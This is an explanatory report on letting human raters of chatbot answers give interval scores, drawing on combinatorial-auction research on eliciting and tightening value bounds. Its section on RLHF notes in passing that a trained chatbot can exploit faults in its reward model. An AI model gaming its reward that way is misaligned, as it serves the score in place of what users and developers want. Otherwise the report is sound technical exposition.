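# Interval Ratings in Reward Learning: What Auctions That Work from Bounds Can Teach

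## What an interval rating is and why auctions suggest it

An interval rating is a judgement given as a lower and an upper bound, such as "between 7 and 9", instead of a single number. This report is about ratings of AI systems' outputs. Companies that build chatbots pay people, called raters, to judge the chatbots' answers, and then use those judgements to train the chatbots.

A user asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, and a rater has to score the reply out of 10. She thinks it is good, but she has not checked one claim about dosage and is unsure how much a missing warning should count. She would say "between 7 and 9" if she could, but the form accepts only one number, so she enters 8. A second rater, a pharmacist, checks everything and also enters 8. A developer who trains on these scores cannot tell which one is more likely to change if the reply is checked further.

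An entry like that 8 is a point rating. Interval ratings would distinguish the two raters. They would also let the developer go back to a rater and ask her to tighten her interval by raising the lower bound or reducing the upper one. The developer could make that request only for the answers where a narrower interval would matter. Researchers who design auctions have worked on such requests for more than twenty years.

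### What training does with a judgement

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A language model produces several answers to the same prompt, and raters judge them. Developers then fit a reward model, which takes any prompt and answer and returns a numerical score. They often build the reward model from a language model by replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behavior, because a chatbot that does so can exploit faults in the reward model. At this stage the chatbot is called the policy, the term for any rule of action that developers train or choose to get a high reward.

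Raters see only a sample of answers and the reward model has to score the rest, so the information in each judgement matters a great deal. Most judgements contain very little. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard set-up as pairwise comparison, in which a rater sees two answers and picks the better one. Developers who collect longer rankings often break them into pairs.

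To get from choices to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Training searches for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and no number of comparisons can determine the scores' absolute level.

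Comparisons were attractive partly because they don't require raters to give numbers. Early systems learned from numbers that people supplied. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form of the method to work in 2011 that replaced numerical rewards with preferences between behaviours. Numbers from people are hard to calibrate, since one rater's 6 is another's 8, and the same rater may grow harsher over an afternoon. A comparison avoids this problem because a harsh rater and a generous one can still agree on which answer is better.

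Comparisons are also quicker than scores, and often more accurate. For *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, with 100 people per task. They randomly assigned each person either to give numbers or to choose which of two items had the larger number, then converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could count errors the same way for both groups. When people judged distances between cities, direct comparisons were wrong 17% of the time and converted numbers 46%. The median time was 84 seconds for comparing and 305 for giving numbers. The two methods were closer on rating advertising taglines, which has no right answer and is probably the most similar of the seven tasks to judging a chatbot. People disagreed 29% of the time when comparing and 31% when giving numbers,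 although those who compared still finished sooner.

A mark from 0 to 100 can pick out one of about a hundred values, but a comparison gives only one bit of information, and that bit is noisy. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two of the authors independently judged the same 200 pairs of answers and agreed on 78% of them.

That bit also doesn't record how much better the winner was. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives two examples. In one, the better answer differs from its rival only in correcting an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, the better answer gives accurate health information and its rival gives dangerous advice. Nearly every rater will choose the better answer both times, so the two improvements look equally important under the Bradley–Terry model. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that uses only comparisons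 can always select the model people most prefer, because comparisons don't determine how to trade a gain on one prompt against a loss on another.

Their remedy was to ask raters how much they would pay for the improvement from one answer to the other. They collected over 25,000 such judgements, and raters reported that naming a sum took roughly 6 to 10% longer than a plain comparison. On judgements held back from training, a model trained on the sums made squared errors about 56% smaller than one trained on comparisons. This test favours the sums a little, since the models had to predict sums, but it does show that the sums were not just noise. Each sum was still a single value, so a rater who would have said "somewhere between $2 and $5" had to choose one figure.

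A comparison is easy to give but provides little information. A numerical rating provides more, but it may imply more precision than the rater has. An interval would let her be only as precise as her knowledge allows.

### Auctions in which nobody can state every value

In a combinatorial auction, bidders can bid on sets of items as well as on single items. A set that a bidder values as a whole is called a bundle. Blum, Jackson and colleagues (2004), in *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning*, use shoes to explain why bidders need bundles: a left or right shoe alone is worth very little, but the pair is worth a reasonable sum. A bidder who had to bid on each shoe separately could not express this. An allocation assigns bundles to bidders without assigning any item twice. After receiving the bids, the auctioneer looks for the best allocation, which in this literature usually means the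 one with the highest total value to the bidders.

The trouble is that m items form 2^m − 1 bundles, which comes to 7 for three items, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Canada's 2014 auction of radio spectrum had 98 items, and so about 3 × 10^29 bundles, but bidders could submit at most 500 bids.

Even one bundle can take a lot of work to value. *iMLCA* (Lubin, Seuken and colleagues, 2020) describes a mobile phone operator in a spectrum auction. A bundle of licences is worth whatever the operator can earn from a business plan that uses it, such as a national phone service. To find the exact value, the operator has to solve a multi-year profit problem, and a bid close to that value often needs board approval. The exact value of oil drilling rights may be impossible to find, because nobody can resolve the uncertainty about the oil before the auction. *Iterative Combinatorial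 Auctions* (Parkes, 2004) points out a similar problem for airlines bidding for landing slots, since the value of a set of slots depends on the timetable and fares the airline would build around it.

Bounds are easier to give than exact values. An operator that cannot put an exact figure on a bundle may know quite well that it is worth between $200 million and $300 million. That range is often precise enough for the auction, depending on everyone else's bids.

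Blum and colleagues give an example with two bidders. Bidder A is a collector who will pay $100 for the complete set of items but no more than $50 for any set with a piece missing. Bidder B will pay at most $50, even for the whole lot. If the auctioneer splits the items, each bidder's share is worth at most $50 to them, so no split can beat the $100 from giving everything to A. The auctioneer can stop there without either bidder working out what the many smaller bundles are worth, because their exact values could not change the result.

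In preference elicitation, the auctioneer asks bidders selected questions and stops once the answers settle the allocation. Hudson and Sandholm (2002), in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, introduced a type of question that bidders can answer approximately, refining the answer only when the auctioneer needs more precision. Kress and Boutilier, in *A Study of Limited-Precision, Incremental Elicitation in Auctions*, studied single-item auctions in which bidders reveal their values with increasing precision and only those who might still win have to continue. Lubin and colleagues built a complete combinatorial auction in which bidders state an upper and a lower bound for each bundle in question and must tighten the bounds only on relevant bundles. In simulations, where bidders know their own bounds perfectly, this auction reached allocations as good as those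 of an earlier design that required exact values.

### From auctions to chatbots

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that people who collect feedback for AI should look at this work. Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Most of the paper concerns raters who disagree, but Section 5 discusses the form in which raters should give their feedback. It refers readers to the literature on preference elicitation, particularly Sandholm and Boutilier (2006), *Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Auctions*, a chapter in a book on such auctions.

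Conitzer and colleagues want a feedback format that is natural to give, informative about what people value and usable in training. Asking raters to sort answers alphabetically would be natural and usable, but it would reveal nothing about their values. Free comments are natural and informative, but hard to train on with current methods. They list formats that designers might offer, including approval votes, comparisons, rankings and imprecise ratings such as "I rate A between 7 and 9".

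Conitzer and colleagues mention intervals only in that phrase. They do not explain how to fit a reward model to intervals or when to ask a rater for a narrower one. In section 5.2, they sketch an interpretation model that would read feedback in any format and convert it into a numerical rating for each answer. This seems to lose the main advantage of intervals. If the model converts "between 7 and 9" into a single number, the developer is left with something like the rater's original 8 and no record of which ratings might be worth a second question. The paper mentions the auction literature and the interval format in the same section but gives no procedure for combining them.

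A brief, narrow search of research preprints found no later system that fills the gap for language models, though one may well exist. The search did find parts of such a system, developed by separate groups. Lubin and colleagues have the full cycle of stating and tightening bounds, but for simulated bidders. Whitfill and Slocum fine-tuned language models on human judgements of how much better one answer is than another, but each judgement was a single number. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, propose an algorithm that learns a reward function from scores with several levels, arguing that such scores are more informative than a yes or no.

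### Where precision matters

The idea that might carry over from auctions is that a value needs to be precise only where more precision could change the decision. Suppose the rater puts answer A between 7 and 9 and answer B between 2 and 4. A is better wherever in those intervals the true values lie, so asking her again which is better would waste her time. Now suppose she puts answer C between 8 and 10. Either A or C could be better, and a narrower interval might show which.

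An auction ends in a decision about who gets what, but in reward learning the policy gives every possible answer some probability instead of picking one winner. Halpern and colleagues show that after ideal training, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is its reward and β sets how hard training pushes towards high reward. Suppose β is 1, one point on the rater's scale counts as one unit of reward, and the answers start out equally likely. A leads B by 3 to 7 points, so when the policy gives one of these two answers, it gives A between 95% and 99.9% of the time. Against C, A could be anywhere from 3 points behind to 1 point ahead, so its share could be between 5% and 73%. Tightening the bounds on A and B would barely affect what users see, while tightening those on A and C could change which of the two answers they see more often. A larger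 β would make small gaps matter more.

Blum and colleagues distinguish between learning a person's whole value function and finding the best allocation, which can take much less information. Reward learning falls somewhere between the two. Only the final policy's behaviour matters in the end, but during training the reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen by generalising from the ones that raters judged. An interval narrow enough to show whether answer A is better than answer B may therefore be too wide for the reward model's other uses of it.

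All this assumes that raters, like bidders, know their bounds and have reason to report them accurately. A phone operator's range for a bundle of licences refers to future profits, which its accountants can estimate more closely if they have to. A rater's "between 7 and 9" may not refer to anything so definite, and Conitzer and colleagues warn that work on elicitation often assumes well-defined and consistent preferences that real people may lack. A bidder who misstates a bound also risks losing a licence it wanted or paying too much for one it did not. But a rater on a fixed fee loses nothing by entering "between 0 and 10" every time, and one with strong views about how the chatbot should behave might gain by misstating both bounds.

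## How an auction finds the best allocation from bounds

An auctioneer who knows only bounds can prove that an allocation is the best one by showing that its lowest possible total value is at least as high as the highest possible total of any other allocation. In *Preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, Conen and Sandholm (2001) proposed a procedure in which the auctioneer asks bidders one question at a time until some allocation meets this condition, but they did not test it. Hudson and Sandholm implemented the procedure and ran it on simulated bidders.

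### The elicitation loop

The auctioneer starts with a list of candidates, meaning allocations that might still be the best. With n bidders and m items the list has n^m entries, because each item can go to any bidder. The auctioneer then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a question about one bidder's value for a bundle.
2. Put it to the bidder and record the answer as a new bound.
3. Work out what the answer implies for that bidder's other bundles.
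4. Prune the list by removing every candidate that another remaining candidate dominates.
5. Stop if one candidate is left, or if all those left have exactly known and equal values.

A candidate allocation's lower bound is the sum of the lower bounds on the bundles in it, and its upper bound is the sum of their upper bounds. One candidate dominates another if its lower bound is at least as high as the other's upper bound.

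Suppose a seller has two items, A and B, and two bidders have given these bounds:

| | A | B | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 4 to 8 | 1 to 3 | 9 to 12 |
| Bidder 2 | 2 to 5 | 3 to 6 | 6 to 8 |

There are four candidate allocations. If bidder 1 takes both items, the total is between 9 and 12, and if bidder 2 takes both, it is between 6 and 8. If bidder 1 takes B and bidder 2 takes A, the total is at least 1 + 2 = 3 and at most 3 + 5 = 8. The last two are worth at most 8, less than the 9 guaranteed by giving bidder 1 both items, so the auctioneer prunes them before asking anything more.

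The remaining rival is the split in which bidder 1 takes A and bidder 2 takes B, with a total between 7 and 14. The auctioneer asks bidder 1 to tighten its bounds on A, then asks bidder 2 to do the same for B:

| Allocation | At the start | Bidder 1 puts A at 7 to 8 | Bidder 2 puts B at 5 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 takes both | 9 to 12 | 9 to 12 | 9 to 12 |
| 1 takes A, 2 takes B | 7 to 14 | 10 to 14 | 12 to 14 |
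| 1 takes B, 2 takes A | 3 to 8 | pruned | pruned |
| 2 takes both | 6 to 8 | pruned | pruned |

The split is now worth at least 12 and the alternative allocation at most 12, so the split is optimal. Neither bidder has stated an exact value. Four of the six intervals are as wide as at the start, and only the lower bounds changed in the other two.

The same two questions would also have been enough to determine the allocation if both answers had been low. With A at 4 to 5 and B at 3 to 4, the split would be worth at most 9, and bidder 1 would get everything. If the answer had been high on A and low on B, the split would have been worth 10 to 12, compared with 9 to 12 for giving bidder 1 everything, and the auctioneer would have needed to ask more questions.

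The example ends in a tie, 12 against 12. Hudson and Sandholm's program can stop there because it needs only one best allocation. Sandholm and Conen's patent on the method (2010) has a stricter rule, under which a candidate whose advantage rests on values alone must be strictly ahead, so both allocations would stay on the list and the questions would continue. The patent also allows looser rules, such as stopping once all the remaining allocations are close enough in value.

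A pruned allocation never comes back, because lower bounds only rise and upper bounds only fall. This is safe if every answer is correct, as Conen and Sandholm assume. But suppose bidder 1 had said A was worth 7 to 8 when it was really worth 5. The auctioneer would still have chosen the split, possibly wrongly, and no step in the loop would reveal the mistake.

### How one answer bounds many bundles

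Step 3 assumes free disposal, meaning extra items never make a bundle worth less, because a bidder can throw away what it does not want. Giving an unsold item to somebody therefore can't reduce the total, so the list of candidates leaves out allocations with unsold items.

Hudson and Sandholm's program stores what it has learned about each bidder in a constraint network. The network has a node for every bundle. Each node holds the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound the auctioneer has been able to prove so far. Arrows run from each bundle to the bundles that have one item fewer. Lower bounds pass up to larger bundles, and upper bounds pass down to smaller ones. If A is worth at least 7, A and B together are worth at least 7. If the pair is worth at most 8, each item alone is worth at most 8.

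Neither inference changed anything in the example, because the bidders had already given bounds for every bundle. In a real auction, every lower bound is zero and every upper bound is infinite before the first question. If a bidder in a ten-item auction then says that the full set is worth at most $300 million, that answer also caps the value of the other 1,022 bundles at $300 million.

The auctioneer can hardly avoid asking about the full set of items. Hudson and Sandholm prove that the auctioneer must establish an upper bound on the full set's value to every bidder who does not win it. Without that bound, the auctioneer can't rule out that giving the bidder everything would be worth more than the chosen allocation.

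A rating scale already has this ceiling, since no answer can score more than 10. But no rule like free disposal connects raters' judgements. If a rater puts one chatbot answer between 7 and 9, we can't deduce a bound on an answer to a different question. A reward model does generalise from one answer to another, but its predictions may be wrong, whereas the inferences in a constraint network must be right if free disposal holds and the bidders' answers are correct.

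### Which questions save the most

Hudson and Sandholm had no real bids to use because no data from combinatorial auctions were public. Existing programs for generating artificial bids gave each bidder only a few bundles to bid on, which left few questions for an auction to avoid asking. They wrote their own generator, which took each bidder's bundles in random order and drew a value for each one uniformly from the range that free disposal still allowed. Almost every bundle was worth something to every bidder. They defended this for spectrum auctions by arguing that a buyer can always rent out or resell a licence.

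They measured success by counting questions and dividing by the number needed for full revelation, in which every bidder states a value for every bundle. With 2 bidders and 10 items, full revelation takes 2,046 answers. Each of their results is an average over 10 random instances. They compared several policies for choosing value queries, which ask a bidder for the exact value of one bundle:

| How the auctioneer chooses value queries | Share of full revelation |
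|---|---|
| At random | Almost all |
| At random, among bundles that some remaining candidate gives to that bidder | 17% with 2 bidders and 10 items |
| The bundle that appears in the most remaining candidates, with ties going to larger bundles | About half |
| The same, with ties going to smaller bundles | All |

Choosing questions at random worked poorly, and its theoretical guarantee is weak. Hudson and Sandholm prove that if the best possible questioner needs q of Q questions, random questioning needs at most (Q + 1) × q/(q + 1) on average. If 100 well-chosen questions out of 2,046 would be enough, random questioning is guaranteed to avoid asking only about 19 on average.

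The big improvement came from leaving out bundles that a bidder could no longer win. In the two-item example, the first round of pruning leaves only A and the pair for bidder 1 and B for bidder 2, so the auctioneer has no direct reason to ask about the other three.

Asking about a bundle that a bidder can't win can still help indirectly. Suppose bidder 2 values the full set at $100, and two rival allocations would each give bidder 2 a bundle worth $50. Bidder 1 would get a different bundle in each, worth anything up to $100. Both of bidder 1's bundles lie inside a larger one that bidder 1 can't win. If bidder 1 says the larger bundle is worth $40, neither smaller one can be worth more, so both rival allocations are worth at most $90 and can be ruled out. Asking only about winnable bundles would have taken two questions. Hudson and Sandholm prove that, because of cases like this, the restriction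 to winnable bundles can at most double the expected number of questions compared with unrestricted random questioning. The restriction is well worth that risk, since it cut the questions from almost all to 17%.

With the restriction, the share of questions needed kept falling as Hudson and Sandholm added items. In *Constructing and Clearing Combinatorial Exchanges Using Preference Elicitation*, Smith, Sandholm and Simmons (2002) found a similar pattern in a market for a team of exploring robots. They had to evaluate a smaller share of the bids as the problem grew.

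Sandholm and Conen's patent describes a less random way to choose what to ask. The auctioneer finds the combination of bundles with the highest lower bound, then asks about another combination whose upper bound exceeds that. A high answer may put the second combination ahead, and a low one helps eliminate it. In the two-item example, this rule leads directly to the split.

Conen and Sandholm originally suggested asking about the bundle that appears in the most remaining candidates. This rule did far worse than choosing at random among winnable bundles, however ties were broken. A developer who revisited the rating that enters the most comparisons would be using much the same rule.

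Hudson and Sandholm also tested questions about rank, such as "which bundle is your third favourite?" *Partial-revelation VCG mechanism for combinatorial auctions* (Conen and Sandholm, 2002) had analysed a search that uses them. The auctioneer starts with the combination that gives every bidder its favourite bundle, which is usually impossible because the bundles overlap, and then checks other combinations in order of decreasing total value. The first possible one is the best allocation. Suppose bidder 1 values A at 4, B at 3 and the pair at 8, while bidder 2 values them at 1, 6 and 9. The search starts at 8 + 9 = 17, passes through impossible totals of 14, 13 and 12, and stops at 10, where bidder 1 gets A and bidder 2 gets B.

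With more bidders, more of the combinations are impossible, and Hudson and Sandholm found that the saving shrank. They also doubted that bidders could answer such questions, since naming a fortieth favourite would probably mean valuing and sorting nearly everything. The general loop avoids both problems by considering only possible allocations and letting the auctioneer choose whichever type of question is easiest to answer.

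### Asking for a tighter bound

A value query still requires a bidder to work out one bundle's value exactly. With Hudson and Sandholm's bound-approximation query, the auctioneer picks a bidder, a bundle and either the upper or lower bound on its value, and asks the bidder only to spend a given amount of time tightening that bound.

To simulate this they had to assume how bounds improve with effort. If a bundle is really worth v and the bidder has spent time t on a bound, with t between 0 and 1, then:

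lower bound = v√t

upper bound = (2 − √t)v

Each request in the experiments was for another 0.2 units of time. For a bundle worth $100 the bounds would develop like this:

| Time spent on each bound | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $200 |
| 0.2 | $45 | $155 |
| 0.4 | $63 | $137 |
| 0.6 | $77 | $123 |
| 0.8 | $89 | $111 |
| 1 | $100 | $100 |

The first fifth of the work removes nearly half the uncertainty, and the last fifth removes about a tenth. An auction that can stop early therefore avoids the least productive work.

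For each possible question, the program tries ten possible true values, evenly spaced between the current bounds. For each value, it calculates the bound that the bidder would return, passes that bound through the constraint network and adds up how much all the relevant intervals would shrink. It then picks the question with the largest expected shrinkage. This worked much better than counting the candidates that a question would affect. However, the program predicted answers with the same formula that the simulated bidders used to produce them, an advantage it would not have with real people.

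With 2 bidders and 8 items, the bidders spent an average of 230 units of time, 77% less than the 1,020 needed to tighten every bound completely. Hudson and Sandholm then alternated the bound-tightening questions with order queries, in which a bidder says which of two bundles it prefers. They counted each order query as 0.1 units, and the average total fell to 172.

The 77% saving is probably overstated. The figure of 1,020 allows two units for each bundle, one for each bound, but in this model a bidder who uses one unit on the lower bound has already found the exact value. If full revelation took one unit per bundle, the total would be 510 and the saving would be 55%, which is still large.

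The formula also puts the true value exactly halfway between the two bounds whenever a bidder spends equal time on each, as the table shows, so an auctioneer could work out the value after the first two answers. Hudson and Sandholm noticed this and reran the experiment with lower bounds that improved in proportion to time, while upper bounds still followed the square root. The results hardly changed, either then or when both bounds improved in proportion to time.

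So the saving does not depend on the exact shape of the curve, but it does require bounds that always contain the true value and always tighten with effort. None of these experiments involved people, so they don't show whether human bounds behave that way. A rater who looks up a drug interaction may discover a problem she had not thought of and want to replace "between 7 and 9" with "between 3 and 8". The loop cannot accept that answer, because it would lower a bound that the auctioneer has already used.

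### Where the savings run out

Order queries are the easiest kind for many bidders to answer, but they can't find the best allocation alone. Suppose bidder 1 prefers A to B and bidder 2 prefers B to A. The auctioneer can conclude that giving each bidder their preferred item is better than the reverse. But giving bidder 1 both items is better still if adding B to A is worth more to bidder 1 than B is worth to bidder 2. The auctioneer can't determine this from each bidder's ranking of their own bundles. Comparing values between bidders requires amounts in a common unit, and auctions use money.

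Pairwise comparisons of chatbot answers have the same weakness, which is why Whitfill and Slocum asked raters for sums of money. Intervals on a scale from 0 to 10 give amounts, but not in a common unit, because raters use the scale differently. An auctioneer can add bidder 1's bounds to bidder 2's, but a developer would have to show that two raters' points meant the same thing before adding their bounds.

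The other limit is that any procedure guaranteed to find the best allocation requires, in the worst case, at least as much communication as sending one bidder's complete list of values. Nisan and Segal (2006) prove this in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*. For 30 items, that list has more than a billion numbers. The result holds for every way of asking questions, even if all bidders are truthful.

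Nisan and Segal's proof uses pairs of bidders whose values mirror each other. Suppose bidder 1 values A at 5, B at 2 and the pair at 9, while bidder 2 values A at 7, B at 4 and the pair at 9. Every full allocation is then worth exactly 9. To prove from bounds that one of them is optimal, the auctioneer has to show that none of the others exceeds 9. This requires an exact upper bound on every bundle in the other allocations, because any slack would allow a total above 9. They show how to build such a mirror image for any list of values, with any number of items.

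Settling for a good allocation instead of the best one doesn't necessarily reduce the communication an auction needs. With two bidders, selling everything as a single lot to the highest bidder always achieves at least half of the greatest possible total value. Guaranteeing more than half takes communication that grows exponentially with the number of items, and for 30 items it takes at least 155 million bits. For some distributions of values, even beating the single lot on average takes exponential communication.

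This is compatible with Hudson and Sandholm's results, because the number of values needed can still grow very fast even as it becomes a smaller percentage of an exponentially growing total. Even with 10 items, the 17% that they needed when asking only about winnable bundles came to 361 exact values, or about 180 for each bidder. The program would also be hard to use for larger auctions because it lists every candidate, and five bidders and 20 items would produce about 95 trillion.

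Auctioneers can do much better if they know something about the bidders' values in advance. Nisan and Segal show that one price per item is enough to support the best allocation if the items are substitutes in a strict sense, meaning that a rise in one item's price never makes a bidder want less of the others. If the items are identical, getting close to the best allocation takes very little communication. If the auctioneer knows only that an extra item is worth less to a bidder the more they already have, finding the exact best allocation still requires exponential communication. But giving out the items one at a time, each to the bidder who gains most from it, guarantees at least half the greatest possible total value.

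The worst case is a bigger problem for auctioneers than for people who collect ratings. It arises because 30 items form more than a billion bundles, and the value of any bundle may not be predictable from its parts, whereas 30 chatbot answers need only 30 scores. A developer who wants the best answer to each of several prompts can settle each prompt separately, because choosing an answer to one doesn't use up anything that another needs. The number of judgements then grows in proportion to the number of answers, although it may still be large.

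Nisan and Segal also prove that any procedure that finds the best allocation must reveal supporting prices, meaning prices at which each bidder would choose the bundle it receives. In the loop above, these prices are only implicit in the bounds, but an auctioneer can also announce prices to show bidders which bounds to tighten.

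## How prices tell bidders which bounds to tighten

With prices, each bidder can work out for itself which of its bounds matter. In the elicitation loop, the auctioneer worked this out by comparing every candidate allocation, which is impossible in a large auction. An auctioneer who quotes item prices announces only one number per item. A bidder subtracts the total price of the items in a bundle from its two bounds on the bundle's value, which gives a range for its profit. It then needs to tighten its bounds only on bundles that might be the most profitable.

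Suppose the auctioneer in the two-item example quotes a price of 6 for A and 5 for B:

| | A | B | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1's value | 4 to 8 | 1 to 3 | 9 to 12 |
| Bidder 1's profit | −2 to 2 | −4 to −2 | −2 to 1 |
| Bidder 2's value | 2 to 5 | 3 to 6 | 6 to 8 |
| Bidder 2's profit | −4 to −1 | −2 to 1 | −5 to −3 |

Bidder 1 can see that B alone would lose money, so it must choose among A, the pair and buying nothing. If it raises its lower bound on A to 7, A earns at least 1 and the pair at most 1. Bidder 2 can see that only B could earn anything, and raising its lower bound on B to 5 shows that buying B would not lose money. The auctioneer obtained the same two changes in the elicitation loop, but here neither bidder was told which bundle to look at or knew anything about the other's values.

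Prices are clearing prices if every bidder gets a bundle it likes at least as much as any other at those prices, and every item with a price above zero is sold. An allocation with clearing prices must have the highest possible total value. Switching to another allocation at the same prices would not raise any bidder's profit, and it would not raise total payments, because every item with a price above zero is already sold. Total value is the sum of profits and payments, so it could not rise either.

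Prices for single items can't always support the best allocation. Suppose two items are for sale. Bidder 1 would pay 3 for the pair but nothing for one item, and bidder 2 would pay 2 for either item or for both. The best allocation gives bidder 1 the pair. Each item would have to cost at least 2 to stop bidder 2 from wanting it, but then the pair would cost at least 4 and bidder 1 wouldn't buy it. Nisan and Segal proved that supporting prices must exist, but these can require a separate price for every bundle and every bidder, so the list of prices may no longer be short.

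Auction designers therefore often keep item prices and accept some error. In this example the best compromise is a price of 1⅔ for each item, at which neither bidder could gain more than ⅓ by switching to something else. If no bidder could gain more than δ by switching, the total value in an auction with n bidders is at most nδ below the best possible.

### Prices and bounds in ICE

*ICE* (Lubin, Juda and colleagues, 2008) describes an iterative combinatorial exchange, where bidders can sell items as well as buy them. Each bidder uses a tree to represent the trades it would consider, and puts a lower and an upper bound on the value of each part. For example, an airline might want two or three evening landing slots and be willing to sell one of its morning slots to help pay for them. It can express this in a tree without listing every combination.

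In each round the exchange picks a provisional value inside every interval, starting halfway between the bounds. It finds the trade that would be best if those values were right and calculates prices that come as close as possible to clearing the market. Each bidder sees the prices and its own part of the provisional trade, and must then tighten its bounds until they show which trade it prefers at those prices.

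This requirement is an activity rule, which sets what a bidder must reveal in a round to stay in the auction. Without one, a bidder would do best to keep its intervals wide and learn from the prices that other bidders' bounds produced. If everybody waited, there would be nothing to learn, and the exchange would become a single round of sealed bids. Lubin, Juda and colleagues suggest penalizing a bidder that doesn't comply by cutting its upper bounds to the current prices, or to its lower bounds where those are higher, so that it can't offer more in a later round.

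Even if all bidders satisfy this rule, the prices might still be too inaccurate to prove that the trade is the best one. In that case, ICE's second activity rule requires each bidder either to reduce the largest error that the prices might contain for its trades or to tighten its bounds enough to show that the error can't be reduced.

The exchange can also stop without accurate prices, because the bounds guarantee that a chosen trade achieves at least a certain share of the best possible value:

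guaranteed share = lowest total value of the chosen trade ÷ highest total value of any trade

In the second total, everything in the chosen trade counts at its lower bound and everything else at its upper bound. The same formula works for allocations in an auction. In the two-item example, giving bidder 1 the pair is initially the best choice at the lower bounds. This allocation is worth at least 9 and the split could be worth 14, so the guaranteed share is 9/14, or 64%. It rises to 10/12 (83%) after bidder 1 tightens its bounds on A, and to 12/12 after bidder 2 tightens its bounds on B.

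This is a better test than comparing one allocation's lowest total with another's highest total, as the elicitation loop did. Suppose a third bidder gets item C in both allocations and values it between 10 and 50. C adds the same amount to both totals, so its exact value can't affect which allocation is better. The simpler comparison would count C as 10 in one allocation and 50 in the other, and might lead the auctioneer to ask for a tighter bound on C unnecessarily.

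Lubin, Juda and colleagues tested ICE on 10 simulated markets, each with 8 bidders and 100 goods of 20 types. The exchange found the efficient trade after about 7 rounds on average. By then, the gap between the bounds on an average part of a tree was still about 62% of the most that part could add to the bidder's value. The price-based rule produced nearly all of the tightening, mostly in the first quarter of the rounds, while the second rule mattered only later.

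### New questions and tighter answers in iMLCA

A bidder in ICE has to set out its whole tree at the start. In MLCA, the auction that Brero, Lubin and Seuken described in *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (2019), the auctioneer instead asks bidders for exact values for a few hundred bundles and uses machine learning to predict the rest. The paper showed how the questions could be changed to accept bounds but left a full auction of that kind to future work. Lubin and colleagues then built one, iMLCA, which has four phases.

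In the first phase, the auctioneer asks each bidder for a lower and an upper bound on 50 bundles chosen at random. No rule limits how wide the intervals are, but a bidder that starts with very wide ones will have more tightening to do later. Bidders can also volunteer bounds on bundles they think are important.

In the second phase, the auctioneer trains a model on each bidder's intervals to predict the bidder's value for every bundle. The auctioneer then finds the allocation that would be best if the predictions were right, and asks each bidder for bounds on the bundle they would receive. If the model has overestimated the value of a bundle, the bidder's answer corrects it. The auctioneer also repeats the calculation leaving out one bidder at a time, because the final payments depend on what the others would have won without that bidder. In the experiments, each bidder received four new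 questions per round, up to a limit of 500 bundles in the largest auctions.

During the same rounds, bidders tighten the bounds that they have already given. The auctioneer first calculates a provisional value for each reported bundle:

provisional value = α × lower bound + (1 − α) × upper bound

Here α is one half or the guaranteed share, whichever is larger. The provisional values therefore start halfway between the bounds and move towards the lower bounds as the guarantee improves. The allocation with the highest total provisional value is the provisional allocation, and the auctioneer looks for item prices that come close to clearing it. Each bidder sees the prices and its provisional bundle. It must then adjust its bounds so that, for some reported bundle x*,

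L(x*) − p(x*) ≥ U(x) − p(x) for every other reported bundle x

where L is the lower bound, U the upper bound and p the price. In words, the worst possible profit from one bundle must be at least as high as the best possible profit from any other. If x* isn't the provisional bundle, it must be strictly better than the others. Otherwise, bidders might satisfy the rule with ties and change nothing, even though the provisional allocation was not the best one.

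### Tightening three intervals

Suppose a bidder has given bounds on three bundles, and X is its provisional bundle:

| Bundle | Value | Price | Profit | Value after tightening | Profit after tightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 to 14 | 5 | 3 to 9 | 11.5 to 14 | 6.5 to 9 |
| Y | 6 to 10 | 2 | 4 to 8 | 6 to 8.5 | 4 to 6.5 |
| Z | 1 to 3 | 4 | −3 to −1 | 1 to 3 | −3 to −1 |

The bidder can ignore Z, which loses money even at its upper bound. Either X or Y could be more profitable, since X might earn as little as 3 and Y as much as 8. The bidder has to close this gap of 5, and here it does so by raising X's lower bound by 3.5 and lowering Y's upper bound by 1.5. X then earns at least 6.5 and Y at most 6.5, which satisfies the rule because X is the provisional bundle.

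If the bidder knows that X is worth at least 13, it may find it easier to raise X's lower bound to 13 and leave Y's bounds unchanged. But it can't satisfy the rule for X by tightening Y's bounds alone, because Y already earns at least 4 and X might earn only 3. If the bidder finds that Y is the better bundle, it has to show that by raising Y's lower bound or cutting X's upper bound until Y is strictly ahead.

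How much a bidder has to tighten its bounds depends on the prices as well as the intervals. If X were free, the bidder would gain between 8 and 14 from it and would not need to tighten anything. Lubin and colleagues chose among nearly equivalent sets of prices partly to reduce the number of bundles bidders had to consider. In their largest auctions, a bidder had to consider about 26 bundles each time it applied the rule, compared with 35 under a simpler way of setting prices.

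A developer choosing chatbot answers doesn't need prices, because each prompt can be settled separately. With every price at zero, the rule requires only that one answer's lower bound be at least as high as every other answer's upper bound. The developer also has all the intervals, and so can find the overlaps instead of leaving that to the raters.

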